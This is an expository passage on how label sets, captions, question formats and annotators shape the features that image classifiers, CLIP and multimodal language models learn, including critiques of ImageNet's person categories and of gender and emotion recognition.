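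*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) reconstructs pictures from the activity in successive layers of SimCLRv2, a contrastive network. The colours become paler in deeper layers, which suggests that the network gradually discards information irrelevant to its training task.

Designers usually have to choose how to alter the photographs. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) explains that if the two versions of a photograph are almost unaltered, a network can match them by simple image statistics and learn little else. It also describes experiments that used naturally occurring pairs of images without artificial alterations, but somebody still has to decide which images form a pair.

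Specialists sometimes make these judgements explicit. *Representation learning of human cortical folding to reveal long lasting neurodevelopmental signatures* (2026) describes training a network on images of the folds in the brain's surface. The usual method crops a picture and enlarges the crop, which teaches the network to ignore a shape's location. A fold's location matters, so the researchers replaced that step. They also added small shifts and rotations to keep the network from relying too much on exact position.

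Like labels, alterations to the training data can influence which features a network learns. For certain simplified models, *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) derives the alterations that would make a network learn the features a designer wants.

An alteration does not always remove the feature it changes. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that designers could make a network ignore colour completely by converting every picture to grey, but they seldom do because colour is useful for tasks such as identifying birds. The paper concludes that teaching networks to ignore certain features cannot fully explain why alterations help. The effect is also a matter of degree. In the car example, if each version has only a one in ten chance of changing colour, the colour code's average loss is 0.41, lower than the 0.69 for ignoring colour, so training still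 favours the colour code.

### Finding objects without labels

Some networks trained without labels can pick out objects, which supports the objection that relevance need not come from a label set. In 2021 Caron and colleagues introduced DINO, a network that learns by matching its outputs for different crops of the same photograph, without comparing them with its outputs for other photographs. They trained it on ImageNet photographs without the labels and found that its attention maps often followed the outlines of objects.

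In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested a later version, DINOv3, on 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs from 625 classes. For each photograph, they found the 11 training photographs with the most similar codes and used their labels to choose an answer. The answer matched the original label 84.2 percent of the time. EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02, which both learned from labels, scored 85.3 and 90.1 percent. DINOv3's codes therefore already group photographs much as ImageNet's classes do. This gives some support to the argument from natural kinds, although the 625 classes leave out most wild animals, where that argument is strongest.

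A label set can influence even a model trained without labels, because it can affect which photographs are in the training data. ImageNet's makers kept only photographs that showed the object they had searched for. Two crops of such a photograph often show parts of the same object, so a network that has to match them learns to recognise that object, whereas two crops of a busy street might show a bus and a shop. Purushwalkam and Gupta reported in 2020 that contrastive methods benefit from training on clean, object-centred photographs like ImageNet's. Developers may also use older collections to choose photographs from the wider web. For DINOv2 in 2023, Oquab and colleagues selected web pictures that resembled those in existing collections, including ImageNet.

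The reply weakens the objection, but it does not show that networks can find objects only in such photographs. A network that finds objects may also fail to separate them from what usually appears with them. In the angler's photograph, one crop may show the fish and another the hands. Training rewards the network for giving the two crops similar codes, so it can learn to associate hands with tench even without the label.

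People also add labels when they use the codes from a network trained without labels to classify pictures. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel the photographs, and for 1,894 of them the annotators accepted a single label that differed from the original. On these photographs, DINOv3 with ImageNet's training labels was right 27.1 percent of the time, close to EVA-02's 26.8 percent. A smaller DINOv3 network that used text descriptions of the classes was right 36.0 percent of the time, although it was less accurate on the photographs as a whole. The two DINOv3 networks differ in size as well as in how they name classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. But it suggests that a network trained without labels can pick up errors from labels people add later.

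### What captions mention

CLIP also uses contrastive learning, but it matches photographs with captions instead of with altered copies. A feature is useful to CLIP if it helps identify the right caption, so what people choose to write in captions affects what the model learns.

People do not write down everything they see. Berg et al. (2012), in *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, used what people mention as a measure of what they consider important. They studied the influence of an object's size and position, the category of object or scene, and how likely a combination is, such as a particular object in a particular scene.

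In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) compared captions for COCO photographs with separate labels of the objects present. Of 73 kinds of object, the one people omitted most was mentioned only about half as often as it appeared. Captions also omit properties. One calls a Vespa scooter yellow, while another does not mention the colour of some yellow bananas, presumably because readers would expect it.

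A classifier that learns directly from such captions learns to predict what people will mention. Misra and colleagues separated this from what is in the picture by using two linked predictions:

P(mentioned) = P(present) × P(mentioned if present) + P(absent) × P(mentioned if absent).

Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the bananas in an image are yellow, people mention the colour of yellow bananas 5 percent of the time, and nobody calls other bananas yellow. The chance that a caption says "yellow" is then 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5 percent. An ordinary classifier would learn to score "yellow" at about 5 percent, even though the bananas are almost certainly yellow. The two-part model can give the colour a high score and its mention a low one.

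This method improved predictions of the captions, raising mAP from 34.0 to 36.3 percent with one type of network. But Misra and colleagues took their vocabulary from the 1,000 most common words in the captions, so what people tend to describe still determined which concepts the model could report. The method also can't learn a concept that never appears in the captions.

Larger collections have the same gaps. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, for words about position, number, absence and time. They then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described something visible in the picture. They estimate that only 0.1 percent of captions describe where one thing is relative to another, and 1.7 percent give a count. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears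 in 3.2 percent.

Training on these captions does little to make a model record whether a cat is to the left or right of a dog. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, that differed in size and amount of training. More computing power improved counting but not judgements about position or time. In their main comparison of five model sizes, none chose the correct spatial description from four options more than 31 percent of the time.

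To test whether instructions could change what people mention, Kamath and colleagues had people write captions for the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from earlier datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

| Information in the caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Kamath and colleagues' instructions |
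|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs were the same, so the instructions probably caused most of the difference. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions called for counts and positions, and the captions included more of both. COCO's instructions had prohibited descriptions of the past or the future. Like a label set, caption instructions therefore affect which properties of a picture appear in the training data.

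Kamath and colleagues also tested whether training on more examples of counting helps a model count. They trained the MLLM LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting. Its accuracy on a counting test rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent after training on the same number of ordinary examples. This modest gain supports their view that the gaps come partly from the training data.

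Not all models have these gaps. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, scored over 98 percent on the same test of position. Their developers have not fully disclosed the training data, so it is hard to say why they did so well. The OpenCLIP results show the limits of adding more web captions, not of MLLMs in general.

### The most prominent object

Captions may also teach models to focus on one object. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, argue that CLIP favours the "most iconic object" in a picture and treats the rest as context. They tested CLIP on COCO, where each picture has labels for an average of 2.9 kinds of object. Its mAP was 36.9 percent, but they had expected 65.8 percent based on its top-1 accuracy.

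CLIP was scored with softmax, which may explain part of this gap, because a high probability for a dog lowers the probability for the sofa beside it. In the same work, CLIP's initial scores on COCO training images reached an mAP of 64.9 percent, so the 36.9 percent figure is not a fixed property of CLIP.

Cropping helped CLIP find the other objects. Chen, Zhou and colleagues took 20 random crops of each picture and raised a class's score if a crop gave clearly stronger evidence for it, which increased the mAP from 64.9 to 70.6 percent. Small objects fill more of a crop, and some crops leave out the most prominent object. CLIP must therefore have had features for many of the objects it missed in the whole picture.

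*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about CLIP. The model can recognise "red" and "square" but often cannot tell which object in a scene is red. Yet simple probes, which work like Hermann and Lampinen's decoders, can often recover information about individual objects from CLIP's image embeddings. CLIP's usual outputs therefore do not show all the features it has.

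### How the question changes the answer

An MLLM can describe a picture without seeing a list of classes, but scoring its answer requires comparing it with a label. Kisel and colleagues tested MLLMs with three question formats. In the first, open format, the model wrote its own answer, and a text-matching program found the ImageNet class with the closest name. In the second, the prompt listed all 1,000 classes, and the third was multiple choice with four options.

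The next table compares the first two formats on the 31,250 photographs, using ImageNet's original labels. "Exact match" counts an answer that is not on the list as wrong, while "nearest match" replaces it with the class whose name is closest. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Open answer | Full list, exact match | Full list, nearest match | Answers not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 26.8 |
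| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 5.3 |

LLaVA-OneVision beats InternVL3.5 with open answers but trails it by more than 20 points with the full list and exact matching. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 do better with the list, while the other two models do better without it. The ranking of these models therefore depends partly on the question format. Corrected labels raise all the scores, as they did with ReImageNet, but the differences between formats remain.

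Some answers outside the list are reasonable. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 5.3 percent of all the photographs, but for 16.4 percent of those in which annotators found no ImageNet class. In one case it answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class.

Scoring open answers also depends on the list, because the matching program has to turn each answer into an ImageNet class. Qwen3-VL's open answers scored from about 58 to 69 percent, depending on the matching program and how it represented the class names. If a model answered "angler" for the tench photograph, the program would have to replace that answer with one of the 1,000 classes, however poor the fit.

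Multiple choice makes the task much easier. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o scored 99.6 percent when the three wrong options were random classes. When the wrong options were classes that EVA-02 tended to confuse with the right one, it scored 90.7 percent. With all 1,000 classes in the prompt, it scored 74.7 percent. Kisel and colleagues say harder options reduce accuracy by 10 to 15 percent, but accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points across the four models in their detailed results.

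The answer options in a multiple-choice question act as a small label set, and they determine which image features are useful. If the options are "tench", "volcano", "toyshop" and "space bar", a model can find the answer from any sign of a fish, or even from a fishing rod. If the other options are also fish, it needs details of the body that distinguish a tench from them. Changing only the incorrect options can therefore change which features matter.

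Easy options can also hide mistakes in the labels. In 36 of the 625 photographs, annotators had replaced the original label. GPT-4o almost always chose the original label when the options included it but not the new one, and chose the new one about half the time when both were available. A high multiple-choice score may therefore show only that the recorded label was the best of the options offered.

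The other pictures in a request can affect the label a model gives to a picture. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o photographs in groups of ten. Its accuracy was 75.8 percent when the groups were random and 86.0 percent when all ten photographs came from the same class. The model tended to give every picture in a group the same label.

The prompts also contain a judgement about which object is relevant. The multiple-choice question asks for the "main object", and the open prompt asks for the "dominant object" and the most specific name for it. But Tsipras and colleagues found that when a picture shows several objects, the recorded label often names a different one. A model can therefore follow the prompt correctly and still be marked wrong. For one photograph labelled "lens cap", Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens", which is not on the list of classes.

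GPT-4o dates from 2024, and technical problems prevented Kisel and colleagues from testing GPT-5. Newer models may be less sensitive to question format. But "main object" would still be ambiguous even for a more capable model, because it could mean the largest thing in the picture, the thing people notice first or the thing someone searched for.

Even when a question asks for every object, its format can affect which ones a model reports. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, asked Qwen3-VL about a street scene in three ways. Without a list of classes, the model's answers included "van", "banner" and "building". With a list, it named a bus and a bicycle, among other things, but not a van or a banner. When asked a separate yes-or-no question about each class, it no longer reported the bus or the bicycle.

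Xie and colleagues think the list encourages the model to add objects that usually appear with the ones it has already named, especially when the visual evidence is weak. Across COCO, 68 percent of the model's answers were correct with a list and 77 percent with yes-or-no questions, averaged over the classes. With a list, the model found 94 percent of the objects present, compared with 90 percent with yes-or-no questions.

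They wanted to use the answers as labels for training other classifiers, so they describe answers such as "van" and "banner" as useless, though not strictly incorrect, because COCO has no such classes. They then combined the two restricted formats and clarified the class names. A classifier trained on the resulting labels reached an mAP of 82.7 percent on COCO, compared with 83.3 percent for one trained on human labels. The MLLM can describe the scene in its own words, but the classifier trained on its labels learns only COCO's classes.

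## Who makes the judgement, and what it does to people

COCO's designers chose 80 classes of object to label, and "van" is not one of them. Other people's choices also affect which features count. Clients who pay for labels write the instructions, annotators apply them to each picture, and users decide what to do with a model's answers. Annotators look at the pictures most closely but often have little say in what the labels record, and the people in the photographs usually have none.

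### Clients and annotators

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for other businesses, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They also interviewed annotators, managers and engineers. They found that annotators' personal opinions rarely affected the labels, because annotators used the client's categories and passed doubtful cases to their managers, who could ask the client. Earlier research on biased labels had mostly blamed those opinions.

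One job in Sofia was for a facial recognition product for mobile phones. The client's email told annotators to draw a box around each face, label it male or female, and assign it to one of four age groups and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". About 98 percent of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, but the list had no label for people from there. An annotator looking at a photograph of a Syrian would have had to choose one of the seven.

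The instructions also determined which details of a face mattered. One age group ran from 16 to 65, so the visible differences between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old did not affect the label. Wrinkles mattered only near the upper limit. When a researcher asked how anyone could tell that a woman was over 65, the annotator who managed the project zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" He added that nobody on the team had asked him any questions about the job.

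A team in Buenos Aires had to invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added others, and wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a separate class. Although the team was free to choose the categories, the quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

Deferring to the client is often sensible, because the client knows what the labels are for. A firm that wants to assess damaged cars should probably decide which scratches count as severe. But many annotators did not know the purpose of their work, and the companies kept little record of who made which decision. Miceli and colleagues chose companies with clear hierarchies, where they expected power to be easier to trace. Their study therefore shows how a client's categories can enter a dataset unchallenged,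 but not how often this happens. Several annotators in Sofia also spoke limited English, so the study may have missed doubts they could have expressed in Arabic.

### What people mention in a scene

Annotators who could decide for themselves what to describe might choose different things. Masuda and Nisbett (2001), in *Attending holistically versus analytically*, showed Japanese and American participants short animations of underwater scenes and asked them what they had seen. Nisbett and Masuda (2007), in *Culture and Point of View*, report that the Japanese participants made 65 percent more observations about the surroundings, such as the colour of the water, and mentioned almost twice as many relations between objects and their surroundings. The Americans were much more likely to begin with a large, bright or fast-moving object, such as a fish.

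The participants then tried to recognise objects from the animations. A new background led the Japanese participants to make more mistakes but had no effect on the Americans. If a classifier made more mistakes when the background changed, researchers would probably say that it relied too much on context.

Nisbett and Masuda attribute the difference to social life, arguing that East Asians have more complex obligations to others and so learn to pay attention to context. Tajima and Duffield (2010) compared Japanese and Chinese speakers in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall* and attributed the Japanese result to the Japanese language rather than to a shared East Asian culture.

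The task may also matter. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, made the fish more eye-catching and tracked the eye movements of Japanese students and Canadian students of European descent. The two groups divided their attention between fish and background in much the same way when they simply watched. Among other students, who knew they would have to describe each scene afterwards, the Japanese looked at the background longer than the Canadians and mentioned it more. The groups therefore differed in what they considered relevant to a description, at least when the fish were this prominent.

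Attempts to confirm a general difference between East and West have had mixed results. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017) repeated three related experiments, not including the one with the fish, with many more participants than the originals. They found little evidence of consistent differences between American students and Asian students living in the United States. In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) did not find the expected divide either, and participants in the Philippines performed much like those in Slovakia. It would therefore be unsafe to use annotators' continent of origin to predict what they will notice.

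Captions provide more direct evidence because they are also training data. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) compared captions in seven languages, written for the same photographs under the same instructions. They translated the captions into English and counted the different objects that each set mentioned. Sets in one language mentioned an average of 2.98 objects per picture, while sets that mixed three languages mentioned 4.35, or 46 percent more. On average, two languages shared only 63 percent of their objects.

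Some of this variation may be between individuals rather than languages. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, point out that the collection used only two annotators per language. They therefore looked mainly for patterns across 31 languages. They calculated how often captions mentioned each kind of thing when it was in the picture.

Animals scored 69 percent on average, people 66 percent and jewellery 7 percent. Animals and people scored high in all the languages, while the scores for sky, plants and mountains, which are usually in the background, varied most between languages. By this measure, speakers of many languages would find the angler and the tench about equally worth mentioning, but ImageNet's list has a class only for the tench.

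Berger and Ponti also compared COCO's English captions with Japanese captions that about 2,100 people wrote for the same pictures. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often, and the English ones mentioned buildings and furniture about 1.4 times as often. Only COCO's instructions told people to leave out unimportant details. But clothing also stood out in the Japanese captions from the 31-language collection, where everyone had the same instructions.

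Models learn these habits from captions. Ye, Santy and colleagues trained copies of one captioning model on translated captions from different languages, and each copy generally did best on new captions from its own language. Translating English captions does not add the details that speakers of other languages would have mentioned. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) describes a method for rewriting such captions to reduce their English bias. The method improved results in German and Japanese.

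### What specialists notice

Other disagreements are about facts, where expertise matters more than culture. Luccioni and Rolnick, in *Bugs in the Data*, asked 20 specialists to check the validation photographs for ImageNet-1k's 269 classes of wild animals. Two primate biologists and a zookeeper checked the primates. The specialists judged 12.3 percent of the 13,450 labels to be wrong. Error rates ranged from 7 percent for birds to 27 percent for reptiles. ImageNet's makers had found far fewer errors in their own checks.

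The worst class was the black-footed ferret, an endangered and mostly nocturnal animal. Only one or two of its 50 photographs showed the right species, and almost all the others showed pet ferrets in people's homes. If the training photographs are similar, a network can use carpets and sofas as evidence for a rare wild animal, and the test will count its answers as correct.

Where the photographers and annotators lived probably mattered too. The class "goldfinch" refers to a species found in Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90 percent of its pictures show something else, mostly the American goldfinch. Of the 25 bird species that have their own class, 60 percent occur in the United States, which has 8.4 percent of the world's bird species. The only eagle on the list, out of about sixty species, is the bald eagle, the American national bird.

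Specialists can correct labels more reliably than crowd workers. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for fine-grained categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels. But expertise does not determine which classes a list should contain. Luccioni and Rolnick object to the class "tusker", an elephant with long tusks, because most tuskers are African elephants, which have their own class. A ranger who protects elephants from ivory poachers might still find "tusker" the more useful label, and would then want a classifier to use the tusks.

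### Household objects in richer and poorer homes

A label can be correct everywhere even if the features that predict it vary from place to place. In 2019 DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems on photographs from Dollar Street, which records household items and each home's country and income. The soap in one British home was liquid in a dispenser. In a Nepalese home it was a plain bar, and some of the systems mistook it for food.

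All six systems did worse on poorer homes. Their accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. DeVries and colleagues say the likely reasons are that the training photographs came mostly from Europe and North America and that the people who collected them searched in English.

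The problem lies in the photographs used to train the systems to recognize soap, not in the label "soap", which a Nepalese family would accept. In 2017 Shreya Shankar and colleagues estimated that about 45 percent of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States and about 3 percent from China and India combined. In such a collection, a pump and a tiled bathroom are good evidence that a photograph shows soap.

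Better models have not necessarily closed the gap. In 2023 Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 models on Dollar Street and a similar collection, and found differences of 7 to 20 percentage points between world regions. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. This means that the best models had improved more in rich regions, not that they did worse in poor ones. Current MLLMs were trained on far more varied pictures and may do better, but a higher ImageNet score is not evidence that they do.

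When test photographs come mostly from one country, the people harmed are those who use the system elsewhere. A blind person who points a phone at a shelf needs it to recognise the products sold locally, and an average score over mostly American photographs is weak evidence that it will.

### ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet-1k has only three classes of people, but the full collection had 2,832 categories under "person", all from WordNet. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published "Excavating AI", an essay about these categories. They found insults, slurs and judgements of character among them. One photograph of a child in sunglasses had the label "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". According to Miceli and colleagues, Crawford and Paglen argued that interpreting images involves questions about "who gets to decide what images mean".

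The labelling procedure made these categories worse. A worker looking for a tench could compare the picture with a definition and check for the right fins. Nothing visible makes someone a failure, so a worker asked whether a picture contained one could only rely on stereotypes about clothes, bodies or surroundings. A network trained on those answers would learn the stereotypes as features of the class.

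Kaiyu Yang, who also led the study of blurred faces in ImageNet, worked with several of ImageNet's creators to filter the dataset's categories, and they published the results in 2020. A small group of graduate students first marked words that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or sensitive, such as terms for sexual orientation and religion. Crowd workers then rated each remaining word from 1 to 5 for how easily it brought a picture to mind.

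| Categories of people | Number |
|---|---|
| In the full collection | 2,832 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 |
| Remaining | 1,239 |
| Remaining and rated at least 4 for ease of picturing | 158 |

More than half of the categories were rejected as objectionable. Only about one in eight of the rest had a meaning that people could readily picture. The second result does more damage to ImageNet's original plan because it concerns words that had not been rejected as objectionable. Whether someone is a philanthropist, for example, depends on what they do with their money, which a photograph cannot show.

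The critique and the filtering had little direct effect on ImageNet-1k scores, which do not involve these categories. The filtering also could not change copies of the collection that people had already downloaded. The group had identified most of the offensive words, but a few graduate students had still decided for everyone which labels were safe.

### Gender and emotion from faces

Some label sets for people contain no insults but still require a model to infer something that may not be visible. For example, a classifier with only the labels "male" and "female" cannot output "neither" or "unclear". Training rewards whatever features separate the faces that annotators labelled male from those they labelled female, such as beards, make-up or hair length. People's own descriptions of their gender are not in the pixels, and they affect the score only if the annotators asked for them.

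In 2019 Scheuerman and colleagues tested how commercial services classified gender in Instagram photographs of people who had stated their gender in hashtags. On average, the services were right for 98.3 percent of cisgender women and 97.6 percent of cisgender men. They classified up to 38 percent of transgender men as women. They were wrong about everyone who identified as agender, genderqueer or nonbinary, because none of the services had a label for them. A test using labels from outside annotators, like CelebA's, would have missed these errors because it would have compared the services' answers with other people's guesses.

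Methods for removing spurious features help little here. Many of the papers Bell and Wang surveyed object to harmful correlations, such as a model's use of gender to predict something else. But if gender is itself the label, appearance is the core feature, and making the model rely on it more consistently does not help a person whose appearance misleads the annotators.

Lists of emotions raise a similar problem. FER-2013, a widely used collection, has seven labels: angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad, surprised and neutral. Its makers found the pictures by typing words for emotions into an image search engine, as ImageNet's makers did with nouns. They cropped each picture to the face and reduced it to 48 by 48 grey pixels. The crop removes context that might explain the expression, such as a funeral, a football match or bright sun, so no model can use it.

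In 2019 Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They asked whether people reliably make a given expression when they feel a given emotion, whether the expression is specific to that emotion, and whether the link holds in different cultures and situations. Adults scowled only roughly 30 percent of the time when they were angry, though this is more often than chance. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have indigestion.

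Suppose people are angry 10 percent of the time, and scowl during 30 percent of that time and 5 percent of the rest. They then spend 3 percent of their time scowling in anger and 4.5 percent scowling for other reasons, so only 40 percent of scowls express anger. If annotators label every scowl "angry", a classifier that repeats the label gets a perfect score on scowls but is wrong about the person's feelings for 60 percent of them.

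Faces do seem to carry some information about what is happening to people. In 2021 Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to examine facial expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or fireworks. But the network had learned to recognise expressions from ratings by English speakers in India, so it could have missed distinctions that people elsewhere would make. The study also did not measure what anyone felt. A model could be shown the surroundings as well as the face, as in some later collections, but the labels in those collections still come mostly from observers.

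Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It classes emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk, which brings separate obligations.

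The Act's explanatory text gives reasons close to those of Barrett and colleagues, including limited reliability and variation between cultures. It does not count detecting a smile as emotion recognition unless someone uses the smile to infer an emotion. The same network, with the same features, can therefore be legal or illegal in a workplace depending on what its output is supposed to mean.

The Act's ban on biometric categories does not list gender, so the Act does not prohibit the two-label classifier as such. An exception also lets companies label lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which might cover an order for seven ethnicity labels like the one in Sofia.

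### Publishing, refusing and sharing the decision

One remedy is to publish the reasons for the labels. Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet's class definitions and annotation guidelines along with the labels. They also report that their annotators, all with a European background, had to look up unfamiliar classes such as "abaya", a robe that many Muslim women wear. Miceli and colleagues want dataset makers to record whose product the labels are for, who chose the categories and who resolved disagreements.

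Such records let outsiders find a questionable choice without inferring it from thousands of pictures. The records do not give outsiders the power to change that choice, and companies may refuse to publish them. The client that ordered the labels for damaged cars asked Miceli and colleagues not to reveal the categories because it considered them a strategic advantage.

Another remedy is to stop using a label set. In 2020 Google's image-labelling service replaced "man" and "woman" with "person". In 2022 Microsoft withdrew tools that inferred emotion, gender and age from faces, but kept them for an app that describes the world to people with poor sight. Those users might reasonably want to know that the person facing them seems to be smiling, even if an employer should not have that information.

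Refusing to label gender or skin colour can also hide unequal treatment. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers were wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. They had to sort the faces by skin type and into two genders to find this. An auditor may therefore need categories that a product should not use, because worst-group accuracy can't be calculated without group labels.

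In 2022, Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed that each party with a stake in a system should collect its own test examples, chosen to reflect its interests. They want people to respond to every claim that a model is fair by asking, "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" The model passes if it reaches an agreed score on the examples, and the parties then discuss its failures. Their interests may conflict, and the method does not require them to agree on a single set of labels.

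Suppose a fishery and a photo archive each test two models, with these percentages of correct answers:

| | Fishery's test | Archive's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |
| Model B | 80 | 78 | 79 |

Model B passes both tests if the pass mark is 75 and neither if it is 85, while model A passes one test in either case. The result therefore depends on who sets the pass mark as well as who supplies the pictures. It also depends on who gets to take part. A fishery can pay someone to collect a few thousand photographs, but people whose faces appear in a dataset may not know that it exists.

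Researchers who defend common benchmarks reply that they need a shared standard to compare models. If each laboratory chose its own labels, a higher score might only mean that the labels were more generous, as EVA-02's different scores on the re-annotated ImageNet photographs show. A shared standard is useful for ranking models as long as it is the same for every model, even if it doesn't suit everyone's purposes.

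This is a good argument for fixed tests, but not for having only one. Every laboratory could run both the fishery's test and the archive's, and researchers could compare models on each. They would lose the single ranking unless somebody decided how much each test should count. ImageNet's top-1 accuracy already includes such a decision. Each class has 50 validation photographs, so dog breeds make up 12 percent of the score and the three classes of people make up 0.3 percent.
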